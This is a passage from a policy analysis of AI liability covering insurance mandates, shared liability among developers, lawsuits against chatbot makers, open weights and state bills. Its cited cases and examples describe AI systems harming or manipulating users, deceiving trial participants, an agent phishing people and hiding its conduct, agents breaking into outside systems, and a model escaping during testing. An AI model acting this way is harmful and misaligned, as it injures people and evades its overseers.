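Insurers must also know what they are insuring against. AI could produce dangers that they recognise but can't measure precisely, and others that they haven't thought of. Trout finds that insurers have done fairly well with the first kind, such as nuclear accidents, but badly with the second, including the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long business closures during the COVID-19 pandemic.

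Trout thinks insurance could greatly improve safety at frontier AI companies, but only with a carefully designed mandate. Insurance could solve the problem of limited assets for smaller developers, but he doesn't expect it to do much about that problem for the richest ones. He estimates that no company could buy more than about $20 billion of cover, a sum Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay themselves. For the richest developers, he hopes insurance would correct other problems, such as overconfidence and pressure from the AI race.

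Trout contrasts two designs. A broad mandate covering many companies and many kinds of harm, with limits of around $100 million, would be easy to satisfy, but insurers would exclude catastrophes wherever they could. He prefers a mandate that covers only the few most advanced developers and only catastrophic harm, with limits of at least $2 billion. It would also bar captives, which are insurance subsidiaries that cover only their own parent company, because a developer that buys insurance from itself gets no outside check. Trout also expects that if captives counted, the largest companies would use them while everyone else struggled to find an insurer.

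Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6–10% of the limit, compared with 0.3–3% for ordinary technology liability. If the true chance of a full payout were 2% a year, a premium of 8% would be four times the expected loss. In the contest, a mandate starts to help a rich leader more than no liability would at a much lower multiple. Trout expects insurers to offer no cover above about $500 million.

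He would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make the insurance industry cover them jointly if they didn't. A mutual would be cheaper and could borrow engineers from its members. It could also cause competition problems, because the leading developers might have a large say in the price their rivals had to pay to stay in the market.

Pricing would be difficult whoever did it. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that insurers will struggle to tell safe AI companies from dangerous ones, as they have with cyber attacks. Trout replies that insurers could still base premiums on things that are easy to check, such as the size of a company's operations and the industries that use its products. Such a premium gives a developer little reason to test more carefully, but it makes fast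 growth more expensive. That would still be useful in a race where the pace is part of the danger.

### Cover that grows with dangerous abilities

Weil would require more insurance as a model's potentially dangerous abilities increase. A company selling a simple chatbot might need very little, while one whose model could help build a biological weapon would need a great deal, however rich or poor it was. If the company couldn't find affordable insurance or raise enough money from investors to cover the risk itself, it couldn't release the system. Weil repeated the proposal in a February 2026 talk at Harvard, announced in the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

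Weil supports compulsory insurance mainly because liability alone does little to restrain a company that is sure its system is safe. With an insurance requirement, the company must also convince an underwriter, who is what Weil calls a more cautious decision-maker. The developer also starts paying for the risk on the day it releases the system, rather than years later after a court verdict.

An insurer has good reason to be more cautious than the developer it insures, because it gets the same premium whether the developer wins the race or comes last, but has to pay if the developer causes an accident. Competition between insurers can weaken that caution, because some will charge too little to win business. An insurer whose assets couldn't cover a large claim also has the same reason to ignore the worst outcomes as a poor developer. For this reason, Trout would accept only insurers with strong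 credit ratings.

Weil doesn't think insurance can cover everything. In 2024 he told AXRP that policies tended to top out at around $10 billion. He would start with a low estimate of what was insurable and raise it whenever a developer showed it could buy more. To account for harms too large to insure, he would have courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident suggested that a much worse one had been possible.

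In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. If releasing the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, the expected cost would be $2 billion, so each victim would receive an extra $20 million in punitive damages. Courts now award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, so this would require a change in the law. Unequal assets would also become a problem again, because a developer with $500 million couldn't pay a $2 billion award unless its compulsory insurance also covered punitive damages.

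### The cover on sale in 2026

Most developers couldn't satisfy a strict mandate today. Ordinary business insurance often covered AI mistakes because the policies predated the technology and didn't mention it, but insurers have started to exclude AI explicitly. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, wrote optional exclusions for 2026 general liability policies. Honigman's *AI Insurance Gap* explains that an insurer that adopts them won't pay for injury or property damage arising from generative AI, which the exclusions define broadly enough to include nearly any system that produces text, images or code.

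Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, warns that insurers are also narrowing AI cover in different ways across cyber, professional and employment policies. A company could therefore hold several policies and find that none of them paid. Most policies already excluded large catastrophes. Trout points out that insurers routinely exclude war, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

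Specialised insurers are filling some of the gap. Testudo, a startup backed by the London insurance market Lloyd's, sells AI cover and advises clients on reducing risk (Ross 2026). In May 2026, PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reported that Munich Re and several startups were selling separate AI liability policies, with limits of $2 million to $50 million and annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars. A $50 million limit may be plenty for a company that uses a chatbot to answer customers, but it is one fortieth of the $2 billion that Trout would require from a frontier developer.

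The frontier developers have ordinary business insurance, but they have had trouble buying as much AI cover as they want. An executive at the insurance broker Aon, quoted in AI Central's *The coverage gap*, thought that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company, but not thousands of claims at once from a fault in a widely used model. Insurance depends on most clients not having an accident in the same year, which is a poor assumption when so many use the same few models.

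OpenAI could not buy enough insurance in 2025 to cover the lawsuits it might face, according to the Financial Times report cited by Econofact. Some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead. OpenAI has considered setting up a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures, but had not done so at the time, according to The Stack's *You've put AI everywhere but can you insure against AI going wrong*. Anthropic is reportedly using some of its own funds to pay its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

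Under these conditions, the effect of a mandate would depend heavily on whether developers could self-insure. If they could, Alphabet would comply easily, OpenAI and Anthropic would need their investors' continued support, and small developers would probably have to leave the market. If they couldn't, a $2 billion requirement might stop all of them until someone created a new insurer. Trout calls halting AI development for lack of insurance a pyrrhic victory. Some people who worry about the race might welcome the halt, but the case for equal liability is only that careful companies won't fall behind.

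### Making rivals pay the shortfall

Friedman would leave the developer's assets limited and make the other frontier developers pay the damages it could not cover. He modelled this shared residual liability on the state guaranty associations that pay claims when an American insurance company fails.

1. A frontier developer causes a catastrophe and a court orders it to pay damages.
2. It pays as much as it can, including anything its insurance covers.
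3. If damages remain unpaid, the other frontier developers must pay the rest between them.
4. Each one's share depends on how risky it is. A formula would estimate this from figures such as computing power and revenue from AI products, much as the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation calculates what American banks pay to insure deposits.
5. Because each developer might have to pay for the others' accidents, it has a reason to watch them and help them become safer.

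Suppose a developer with assets of $20 billion causes $100 billion of harm, leaving $80 billion unpaid. If three others have 50%, 30% and 20% of the computing power and revenue counted in the formula, they owe $40 billion, $24 billion and $16 billion. The victims are paid in full if all three can pay. Friedman mentions an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. That is about thirty times the combined shareholders' equity of Alphabet and Meta at the end of 2024, so shared liability would not guarantee full payment for a disaster of that size.

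The proposal does little to make the poorer developer's incentive equal to the richer one's. In the contest, the follower still pays only 0.3 per unit of speed because it has only 20 in assets to lose. If the leader owes the remaining 80 whenever the follower has an accident, the leader can't reduce that bill by slowing down, because the bill depends on the follower's speed. Neither developer therefore changes its speed, and the leader's chance of winning stays at 48%, but its expected profit falls from 20.7 to 8.9. If the developers don't cooperate, the rule only moves money from the leader to the follower's victims.

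But shared liability gives the leader a good reason to cooperate. Suppose the leader invents a safety tool that halves the risk of an accident per unit of speed. Without shared liability, giving the tool to the follower lowers the leader's payoff from 29.0 to 27.4, because a safer follower pays less in damages and races faster. With shared liability, giving it away raises the leader's payoff from 17.5 to 21.1, even though its chance of winning falls from 57% to 55%.

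This effect weakens when several companies divide the bill. If the leader owes only a quarter of the shortfall and the rest of the example stays the same, it expects 26.1 from keeping the tool and 25.8 from sharing it, so it keeps the tool. It shares only if it owes more than about 32%. Friedman expects companies to solve this by making joint agreements or forming mutuals, as many of the largest American law firms have done for their own liability insurance. Rival AI developers may find it harder to trust each other with information about their systems.

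The formula also determines who bears the burden. Computing power and revenue are easier to measure than safety, and a developer with more of both can probably do more damage. But if shares depend only on those measures, two companies of the same size would owe the same share even if one spent five times as much on testing. The largest developers would bear the heaviest burden, and they are likely to be the leaders and the ones most able to pay. A small developer would owe little for their accidents, while they would owe a lot for its accidents. This would tend to narrow the gap between large and small developers.

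Friedman would allow other rules alongside his. If each developer had to buy insurance, the others would pay only for losses beyond its coverage. The poorer developer would then pay for more of its own risk through its premium, and the larger ones would risk paying less on its behalf.

### The nuclear precedent

The United States already makes companies in one industry share the cost of each other's accidents. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 was meant to reassure companies that a single disaster at a nuclear plant wouldn't ruin them. Each plant's operator must buy private insurance, which pays first. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, the operators of all the large reactors in the country contribute, up to a fixed maximum for each reactor. The industry owes nothing beyond that total, and Congress decides what further help victims receive.

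The second layer resembles Friedman's proposal, but the act has a cap, and the maximum contribution per reactor doesn't depend on how safely an operator runs its plant, so inspectors and first-layer premiums have to encourage care.

A cap can make the burden equal by lowering it for everyone. If no developer could owe more than 20, each would pay 0.3 per unit of speed regardless of its wealth, and the leader's chance of winning would be 64%. The developers' combined speed would be 25 units, compared with 15 if both had to pay in full, and expected harm would rise from 22.5 to 37.5.

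Van der Merwe and colleagues suggested the act as a possible model for AI, and Weil disagreed. He accepts that nuclear regulators know how to make a plant safe, so the public can take on the risk above the cap without much danger. But he argues that nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, and that no rules short of a worldwide ban on the most powerful models would guarantee it. In his view, developers therefore need to bear the cost of the worst outcomes, directly or through insurance. Weil thinks the act makes sense only if liability is meant to compensate victims rather than prevent accidents.

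Trout is less worried about a cap, as long as it is high. He thinks that once the possible damage is large enough, a larger bill would hardly make a company more careful, while a cap would make insurance cheaper. In the care example, however, raising the harm from 100 to 400 raises a solvent developer's care from 9 units to 19. A real company may run out of useful precautions sooner, because it can hire and test only so much in the months before a release. But it can always delay the release, and a cap makes delay harder to justify. Weil told AXRP that he wants a company with doubts about a system to hold it back for six months until better safety tools exist.

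## What happens when developers differ in the risks they create?

Even if insurance made every developer able to pay for the harm it caused, developers would still owe different amounts, because some systems are more dangerous than others and some victims can sue more easily. In the formula for expected liability, a system's danger affects the chance and size of harm, while the ease of suing affects the chance that the developer has to pay. Differences in expected liability that come from danger are deserved, but those that come from the ease of suing are distortions.

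In the lottery contest, speed again costs the leader 1 per unit and the follower 2, and the prize is 90. Each unit of speed normally adds 1.5 percentage points to the chance of an accident that causes harm of 100.

| Situation | Leader's charge per unit | Follower's charge per unit | Leader's chance | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems equally dangerous, both developers always pay | 1.5 | 1.5 | 58% | 22.5 |
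| Leader's system twice as dangerous, both always pay | 3 | 1.5 | 47% | 26.4 |
| Leader's system twice as dangerous, but the law charges both the same | 1.5 | 1.5 | 58% | 35.6 |
| Systems equally dangerous, but the follower pays only one time in five | 1.5 | 0.3 | 48% | 28.1 |

If the leader's system is twice as dangerous as the follower's, full liability makes the follower slightly more likely to win. Charging both developers the same amount would keep the leader ahead but cause much more harm. If the follower is ahead only because its victims rarely collect compensation, the ranking changes in the same way, but expected harm rises.

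### Users

OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health and wellness questions every week, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. A fault that hurt one in a million of them each week would hurt 300 people, while the same fault in a chatbot with 3 million such users would hurt three. The larger developer should expect to pay more in damages, and the part of the difference that comes from hurting more people is deserved.

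If one round of testing protects all users, a developer's total cost grows more slowly than its number of users. In the earlier care example, a fourfold rise in expected harm only about doubles the total cost of the developer with cheap care, from 19 to 39. With four times as many users, its cost per user would fall by about half. Having more users therefore helps a developer compete for customers, but the larger total cost at stake in each release gives it more reason to delay the next one. The saving per user is smaller for precautions that grow with use, such as staff who review worrying conversations.

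Popularity also makes a developer easier to sue, and this part of the difference in liability is a distortion. Ramakrishnan notes that many complaints against OpenAI repeat the allegation that it rushed the testing of GPT-4o. Lawyers who have studied that launch for one client can reuse their work for the next, while someone harmed by an obscure chatbot has to start from nothing.

### Where the lawsuits have landed

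The first prominent case was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought by a mother whose 14-year-old son killed himself after becoming attached to a chatbot on the Character.AI app. A federal judge in Florida let most of the claims go ahead in May 2025, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026. *Raine v. OpenAI*, the suit mentioned earlier over the hurried testing of GPT-4o, was filed in San Francisco in August 2025. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025, and at least four more suits were filed against the company on a single day that month. A complaint from December 2025 alleges that Microsoft, a much richer company, approved GPT-4o's release knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short.

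In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three new suits against OpenAI in San Francisco. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. His parents say that ChatGPT led him from Stoic philosophy towards nihilism over three months and did not alert them when he asked about ending his life, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). The other two plaintiffs say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) lists product liability, negligence, invasion of privacy and wrongful death among the claims.

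Later that month, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI in the same court. They allege that GPT-4o wrote a 25-day plan for stopping her seizure medicine and advised her to hide it from a doctor. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* (2026) notes that the medical findings don't establish that ChatGPT caused her death. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said newer models were better at recognising urgent situations, but it had not yet answered in court.

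Claims can also come from people who never used the product. A woman sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

All these suits concern consumer chatbots. That focus is partly justified, since a chatbot that talks privately with troubled people for months probably creates more risk of suicide than software that sorts invoices. But a chatbot is also easier to identify than a model inside another firm's product, because it leaves a transcript of what it wrote.

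Liability also depends on the kind of injury. Negligence law mainly protects people against physical injury and property damage, and usually gives much less protection against purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan imagines a small business whose AI customer-service agent makes an offer by mistake, and a customer who loses money by relying on it. As he reads current law, the developer owes the customer nothing, and the business probably doesn't either. A developer that sells mainly to companies could therefore do as much harm in dollars as the maker of a popular chatbot and face much less liability.

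Claims over the 2026 incidents in which developers' own agents entered outside computer systems would face a similar obstacle. Ramakrishnan discusses an agent that repeatedly enters someone's database without damaging it, forcing the owner to spend heavily on investigation and protection. A human who did this might break federal computer-crime law, but tort law gives the owner no remedy. He proposes a new duty for developers to take care that their agents don't do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. If an agent escapes during internal testing, product liability probably doesn't apply either, which leaves negligence as the main basis for a claim.

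Pending lawsuits can even make a developer move faster. Ramakrishnan warns that a company facing a judgment it could never pay has reason to gamble on a risky release that might earn enough to save it, because another disaster would cost it little more. A developer that victims can easily sue might therefore move faster than one with a clean record.

### Passing the cost to customers

Developers can recover more of what they pay by raising prices when their rivals' costs rise too. In the earlier market with unit costs of 1 and 2, charging both developers 3 raises the price from 4.33 to 6.33, so customers pay two thirds of the charge. If only the leader is charged, the price rises by only 1, and the leader's market share drops from 59% to 29%. Under a distorting difference, the developer that is charged more therefore loses customers as well as paying damages.

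Businesses that buy access to a model can also bargain over the price. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market in which one developer sells access to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use the model in a customer chatbot. The paper first considers the case where only the agencies pay for the chatbot's mistakes. The developer still spends money on safety because it can charge more for a safer model, but it may spend too little because it keeps only part of the gain.

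An appendix makes the developer liable as well. Spending on safety then rises or falls with

(1 − a − a_p − w) × (b + b_p)

Here 1 is the highest price any customer would pay, w is the cost of running the model, b is the accident cost that safety training can reduce, and a is the agencies' other costs. The developer's liability adds b_p, which training can reduce, and a_p, which it can't.

Suppose a and w add up to 0.4 and b is 0.02. Without liability for the developer, the product is 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012. If liability adds 0.01 to the reducible cost and 0.06 to the fixed cost, the product rises to 0.54 × 0.03 = 0.0162, and the companies spend more on safety. If it adds 0.3 to the fixed cost instead of 0.06, the product falls to 0.009, and they spend less. Liability gives the companies a direct reason to prevent accidents by making each one more expensive, but it also reduces the profits that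 make a safer product worth paying for. With these figures, liability lowers spending on safety once it adds more than 0.2 to the fixed cost.

If the law merely moves existing liability from the agencies to the developer, neither profits nor spending on safety change. The developer charges the agencies a higher fee, and they accept it because they no longer pay for accidents. For a business service, then, whom the victim sues matters less than whether the law makes the industry pay for harm it did not pay for before. Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophes and races between developers and assumes that the agencies are identical, so it is most useful for everyday mistakes.

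### Controlled access and open weights

A developer can keep a model on its own computers and let customers use it through a controlled connection, or it can publish the weights. In the first case, it can record what users do, block them and withdraw the model. OpenAI, for example, removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, the day after the estimated date of Wan's death. A developer can't recall copies of published weights, so a dangerous model may go on doing harm for years.

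Publishing a model can increase the danger while reducing the developer's expected liability. Ramakrishnan points out that if a criminal uses an open model in a cyberattack, the victims will often struggle to show which model was used, whereas a controlled service may have a log. Suppose the chance of a $1 billion attack is 2% with controlled access and 4% with publication. If victims could prove their case half the time against the controlled service but one time in ten against the open model, the developer's expected liability would be $10 million with controlled access and $4 million with publication.

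Ramakrishnan thinks negligence partly corrects this, because a court may find that publishing a dangerous model was itself careless. Strict liability adds no such penalty. But victims can make this argument only after identifying the model. They are more likely to do so after a spectacular attack, which investigators will study closely, than after an ordinary fraud. Weil thinks courts could plausibly hold Meta liable if terrorists used a modified version of one of its open models to build a biological weapon.

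The lighter charge may be partly defensible, because open models also help people who pay the developer nothing, including those who defend computer systems. Ramakrishnan considers it unsettled whether attackers or defenders gain more. Tsoy finds that companies relying on an open model usually end up with less safety training in total, because when a developer serves many companies, its safety training benefits all of them.

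The lower liability charge for publishing weights probably helps followers more than leaders. A leader that publishes its weights gives rivals its best work, which may cost it more than it saves in liability.

### Being first with a new ability

In April 2026, Anthropic claimed that one of its newest models had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The first developer to reach such an ability cannot learn from earlier failures the way later developers can.

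Suppose the first release has a 4% chance of causing $10 billion in harm, and the lessons from it cut the chance to 1% for the next developer. Under strict liability, if both always pay for the harm they cause, the first developer's expected cost is $400 million and the second's is $100 million. The difference is deserved because the first release is more dangerous. But the second developer gets the lessons free, so strict liability gives each developer a reason to let someone else go first.

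Negligence law tends to favour the first developer. Before anyone has found a precaution, victims will struggle to show that the first developer should have taken it, unless the release was plainly reckless. Once that developer has found one, courts can expect later developers to take it. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could strengthen this effect with extra penalties, or even personal liability for directors, when a developer causes a catastrophe after omitting a precaution that a comparable developer had used. But later developers can copy only the precautions they know about, and liability also affects how much developers reveal.

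### The price of candour

A company that tests a model thoroughly creates records. If the model later hurts someone, those records may help the victim prove that the model caused the injury and that the company knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan therefore expects liability to discourage developers from investigating their systems and disclosing what they find. Carmakers and chemical companies have the same incentive, but American regulators can order them to run tests or report dangers. AI developers face much less pressure of this kind.

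Suppose a developer that avoids looking for problems has a 5% chance of causing $1 billion of harm and, if it does, a 20% chance of having to pay for it. It expects to pay $10 million. A more candid rival investigates, which cuts its chance of causing the harm to 4%. But the rival's records raise its chance of having to pay to 50%, and punitive damages raise the amount to $1.5 billion. The rival expects to pay $30 million, although its system is safer. To lower that to $10 million, its investigation would have to cut the chance of harm to about 1.3%.

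The suits against OpenAI give some idea of how this works. The Raine complaint alleges that its chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled safety staff who wanted more time for testing. Nobody could make that allegation about a company without safety staff. In the Wan case, the family's lawyers use OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rulebook for model behavior. According to IBTimes UK, users can't override the rulebook's ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but its guidance on medical advice has less force. The lawyers argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build the stronger safeguard. They would have had less evidence for this argument if OpenAI had published no rulebook.

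Openness can also help a defendant. OpenAI cited its published safety scorecard in its answer to the Raine suit. Lawsuits can reveal hidden information too, since victims who have to prove carelessness have reason to look for it. Ramakrishnan cites research showing that private lawsuits have helped start car recalls. It isn't clear which effect is stronger in AI, and the suits so far don't show that any developer has tested less because of them.

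Switching to strict liability wouldn't solve the problem. Evidence that a developer knew of a danger could still increase the damages, and evidence that its model caused the harm would help victims even more, because they would no longer need to prove carelessness.

A better reply is to increase the expected liability of developers that have no records. Under Ramakrishnan's proposal for plainly unacceptable behaviour by a model, victims could reach a jury without the developer's internal records, so having none would protect the developer less. If the developer also had to prove that it had taken care, good records would become its main defence. Courts could also treat missing test records as evidence of fault. In the example, the developer without records would expect to pay as much as the one with records if the missing records raised its chance of paying from 20% to 60%. To apply such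 a rule fairly, courts would have to decide which tests a careful developer would have run.

Ramakrishnan also suggests that legislatures could allow extra damages against a developer that loses a case if it had failed to look for the harm, report it or employ independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, directors who had not hired such evaluators could be personally liable. He doubts these measures would be enough, partly because they apply only after a victim has won. He wants the law to require developers to investigate their systems and let independent experts or officials check the work before anyone is hurt.

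### When developers disagree about the danger

A developer's own view of the risk can considerably change its chance of winning the contest. Suppose both systems add 1.5 percentage points of risk per unit of speed, but the follower thinks the true figure is a tenth of that. The follower then acts as if its charge were 0.15, while the leader expects a charge of 1.5. The leader's chance of winning is 46%, compared with 58% if both had believed the true figure. If instead the leader underestimates the risk by the same factor, its chance rises to 75%. In both cases the more worried developer loses ground, and it gains nothing from being right unless an accident happens.

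Weil told AXRP in 2024 that people at Anthropic, and some at OpenAI and DeepMind, would respond more strongly to liability than Meta, which then employed Yann LeCun, a prominent researcher who didn't take the risk of human extinction seriously. Small accidents can correct such differences, because a sceptical company learns from the judgments it has to pay, but no company can learn this way from a catastrophe that has never happened. When several developers estimate the same danger, the one with the lowest estimate has the least reason to slow down, so the race tends to favour whoever underestimates the danger most.

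In arguing for liability, Weil assumes that a developer sees the danger but bears too little of it. In his example, a company has a one in a million chance of destroying the world and a 50% chance of making $100 billion, which is a good bet for the company but a bad one for everyone else. The AXRP interviewer replied that many people put the chance of disaster from AI above 10%. If they are right, developers already have strong selfish reasons to be careful, and those that race anyway may be misjudging the danger. Liability does little to correct that mistake unless someone with a different view, such as an insurer, also influences the developer's decisions.

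Negligence works better than strict liability when developers doubt the harm, provided that courts set a clear standard. In the earlier example with due care at 6 units, doubting the harm has the same effect as doubting that victims can prove their case, so the developer with cheap care still complies if it expects only 12% of the true harm. Under strict liability, the same belief would cut its care from 9 units to 2.5. Much milder doubts would stop the developer with expensive care from complying with the negligence standard. Courts must also judge the danger when they set the standard, and a court that shares the developer's doubts will require less care.

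## Whom does a "uniform" rule leave out?

A rule with the same wording for every developer can still affect them unequally, and real proposals are seldom that uniform. Lawmakers usually limit AI liability rules to very large models or very large accidents, and some bills protect developers that publish reports about their safety work.

The table lists four American measures. The figure of 10²⁶ is the number of calculations it takes to train a model.

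| Measure | Effect on liability | Developers it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute model bill | Strict liability for catastrophic harm | Those whose general-purpose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations | Proposal from July 2026 |
| Rhode Island S0358 | Strict liability for harm to people who weren't using the system | Those above set levels of computing power and cost | Died in June 2025 |
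| Illinois SB 3444 | Shield from liability for "critical harms" | Those above 10²⁶ calculations or $100 million of computing that publish safety documents | Returned to the Assignments Committee in May 2026 |
| California SB 813 | No shield, but an audit counts as evidence | Any developer that chooses an audit | Law since September 2026 |

### Strict liability above a line

The model bill summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make developers strictly liable only for AI models large and powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and only if the model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, did at least $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. The bill exempts universities and companies that build products on someone else's model, and it voids contracts that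 would make those companies cover the developer's liability. Below either threshold, developers would still face ordinary negligence and product liability law.

The harm can come from one event or build up over any twelve months, which makes the threshold easier for a popular system to reach. If a chatbot with 300 million weekly users had a fault that killed one in ten million of them each week, it would cause more than 100 deaths within a month. The same fault in a chatbot with 3 million weekly users would kill about 16 people in a year, so that chatbot's developer would stay under ordinary law.

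The compute threshold matters more in a race. In the lottery contest, speed costs the leader 1 per unit and the follower 2, and strict liability adds 1.5 for a developer that can pay. If the bill covers both, the leader's chance of winning is 58%. If the follower's model is instead just below 10²⁶ calculations and the follower takes due care, it owes nothing under negligence. Leaving aside the cost of that care, the follower's cost stays at 2 while the leader's rises to 2.5, and the leader's chance falls to 44%. If the smaller model is just as dangerous per unit of speed, expected harm is 30, compared with 22.5 when the bill covers both.

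Staying below the line also makes progress harder, because it limits training. The follower gains from staying there only if the limit adds less than 1.5 to its cost per unit of speed.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that thresholds of this kind go out of date. Lawmakers set many of them before developers began using extensive extra training to produce "reasoning" models, which were plainly at the frontier but fell below the thresholds. Ball also estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves by around 400% a year. Even if efficiency only quadruples, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ calculations to train this year would take 5 × 10²⁵ next year. The developer that built it first would be strictly liable, while one that matched it a year later would not. Part of that difference may be justified, since people would have had a year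 to prepare for what such a model can do.

A fixed threshold can also cover too many companies. As developers use more computing power, smaller firms will eventually cross a threshold that once applied only to frontier developers. Ball would therefore write rules for companies instead of models.

Rhode Island's S0358 had a threshold for the model but no minimum harm. Its sponsors told What's Up Newp (2025) that it dealt only with accidents the user never intended. In an example from Weil, who helped design the bill, someone tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides what it has done. Under current law, the victims would have to name a precaution the developer should have taken. Under the bill, they would have to show that the conduct would be a tort if a person had done it, and that neither the user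 nor any company that adapted the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then have to pay.

Someone whose identity was stolen by an agent just below the threshold would again have to find a precaution that the developer failed to take. A similar House bill, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025), would also have treated a company as a developer if it spent enough computing power and money further training someone else's model. Liability would therefore stay with the original developer after a small adjustment, but a large one could make a second company liable as well.

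A Senate committee held S0358 for further study in March 2025, and the bill died that June, according to BillTrack50's *RI S0358* (2025). The next year's version, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026), would have given developers a complete defence, including against claims under existing law, if their model had met the standard of care for humans who do the same work. Developers might therefore have wanted to cross the threshold, because those above it could escape an ordinary negligence claim by showing that their medical chatbot did as well as a careful doctor, a defence not guaranteed to developers below it. Rhode Island still had no comprehensive law on the behaviour of AI systems in mid-2026, according to Ungovr's *Rhode Island* (2026).

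### A shield for the largest models

Illinois SB 3444 would reverse the advantage by protecting only developers above the line. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* defines a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from conduct by the model, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer would owe nothing if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before release, and had published a report on its tests.

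The bill would make developers liable for moderate accidents but not for the worst ones. If a model acting by itself committed a crime that caused $900 million of damage, its developer could owe the whole sum, but if the damage were $5 billion, the developer could owe nothing. Developers would therefore have more reason to prevent the smaller accident. If a criminal used a model to cause $2 billion of damage without one of the listed weapons, however, the harm would seem to fall outside the shield's definition because a person was directing the model.

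A developer just below the line would have no shield. If its model helped someone build a chemical weapon, the developer would face ordinary liability, while a larger rival whose model gave the same help might owe nothing. The larger model is probably the more dangerous one, so the argument for liability supports the opposite result.

The conditions also would not create a common standard of care. Each developer would write its own protocol and could redact trade secrets from it. The protocol would need only a high-level summary of the developer's testing, thresholds and safeguards. A developer that promised very little would get the same shield as one that promised a great deal, and might even be safer legally because it would have fewer promises to break.

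Developers could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by giving a federal agency access to their models for evaluation, if they already had a similar protocol. These routes would involve more outside checking than the basic one, but developers would not have to use them.

In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), Drexel University law professor Anat Lior said the bar was very low because intent would be so hard to prove. Other experts thought the bill was unlikely to pass. The bill returned to the Senate's Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026, the day its last committee deadline expired, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). BillTrack50 (2026) showed no further action in July.

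### Optional audits in California

An early version of California's SB 813 would also have protected developers that met third-party standards from liability claims. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2026) describes the protection as a legal presumption in favour of developers whose models had a certificate.

The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 contains no such protection. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to set up a system for approving "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. Developers don't have to hire one. If a developer does and someone later sues, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Failing to meet a standard doesn't by itself make a developer liable.

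SB 813 has no size threshold, but its practical benefit may go mainly to large companies. An audit costs money whatever the developer's size, and a small company may not be able to afford the evidence that a larger rival can show a jury. An unfavourable audit could also help the victim's case, so a developer with doubts about its system has a reason not to request one.

Other state laws set the line by revenue. Illinois SB 315 requires annual outside audits only of frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. A frontier developer with $490 million in revenue could therefore skip an audit that a rival with $510 million has to pay for, even if their models were identical. McDermott describes the Illinois rules as closely aligned with New York's RAISE Act, which began as a bill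 covering models built with very large amounts of computing power or money.

### Protection in return for certification

Ball, who thinks liability is a poor way to deal with customers who misuse AI, would let each developer choose between two sets of rules.

1. A legislature sets up a government commission. The commission licenses private bodies, independent of the industry, to write safety standards.
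2. A developer may apply to one of these bodies for certification. The body checks that the developer meets its standards and audits it every year.
3. A developer with a certificate owes no tort damages when other people use its models to cause harm.
4. The developer loses this protection if it has been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body withdraws the certificate.
5. The commission can cancel a private body's licence for negligence. Every developer that relied on that body then loses its protection.

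Ball compares AI with the telephone network. If a criminal defrauds people by phone, the victims can't sue the phone company. Developers that hold a certificate would still be liable for accidents they cause themselves, such as a model that escapes during internal testing and starts defrauding strangers. So the scheme would not have excused developers for the 2026 incidents in which their own agents broke into outside systems.

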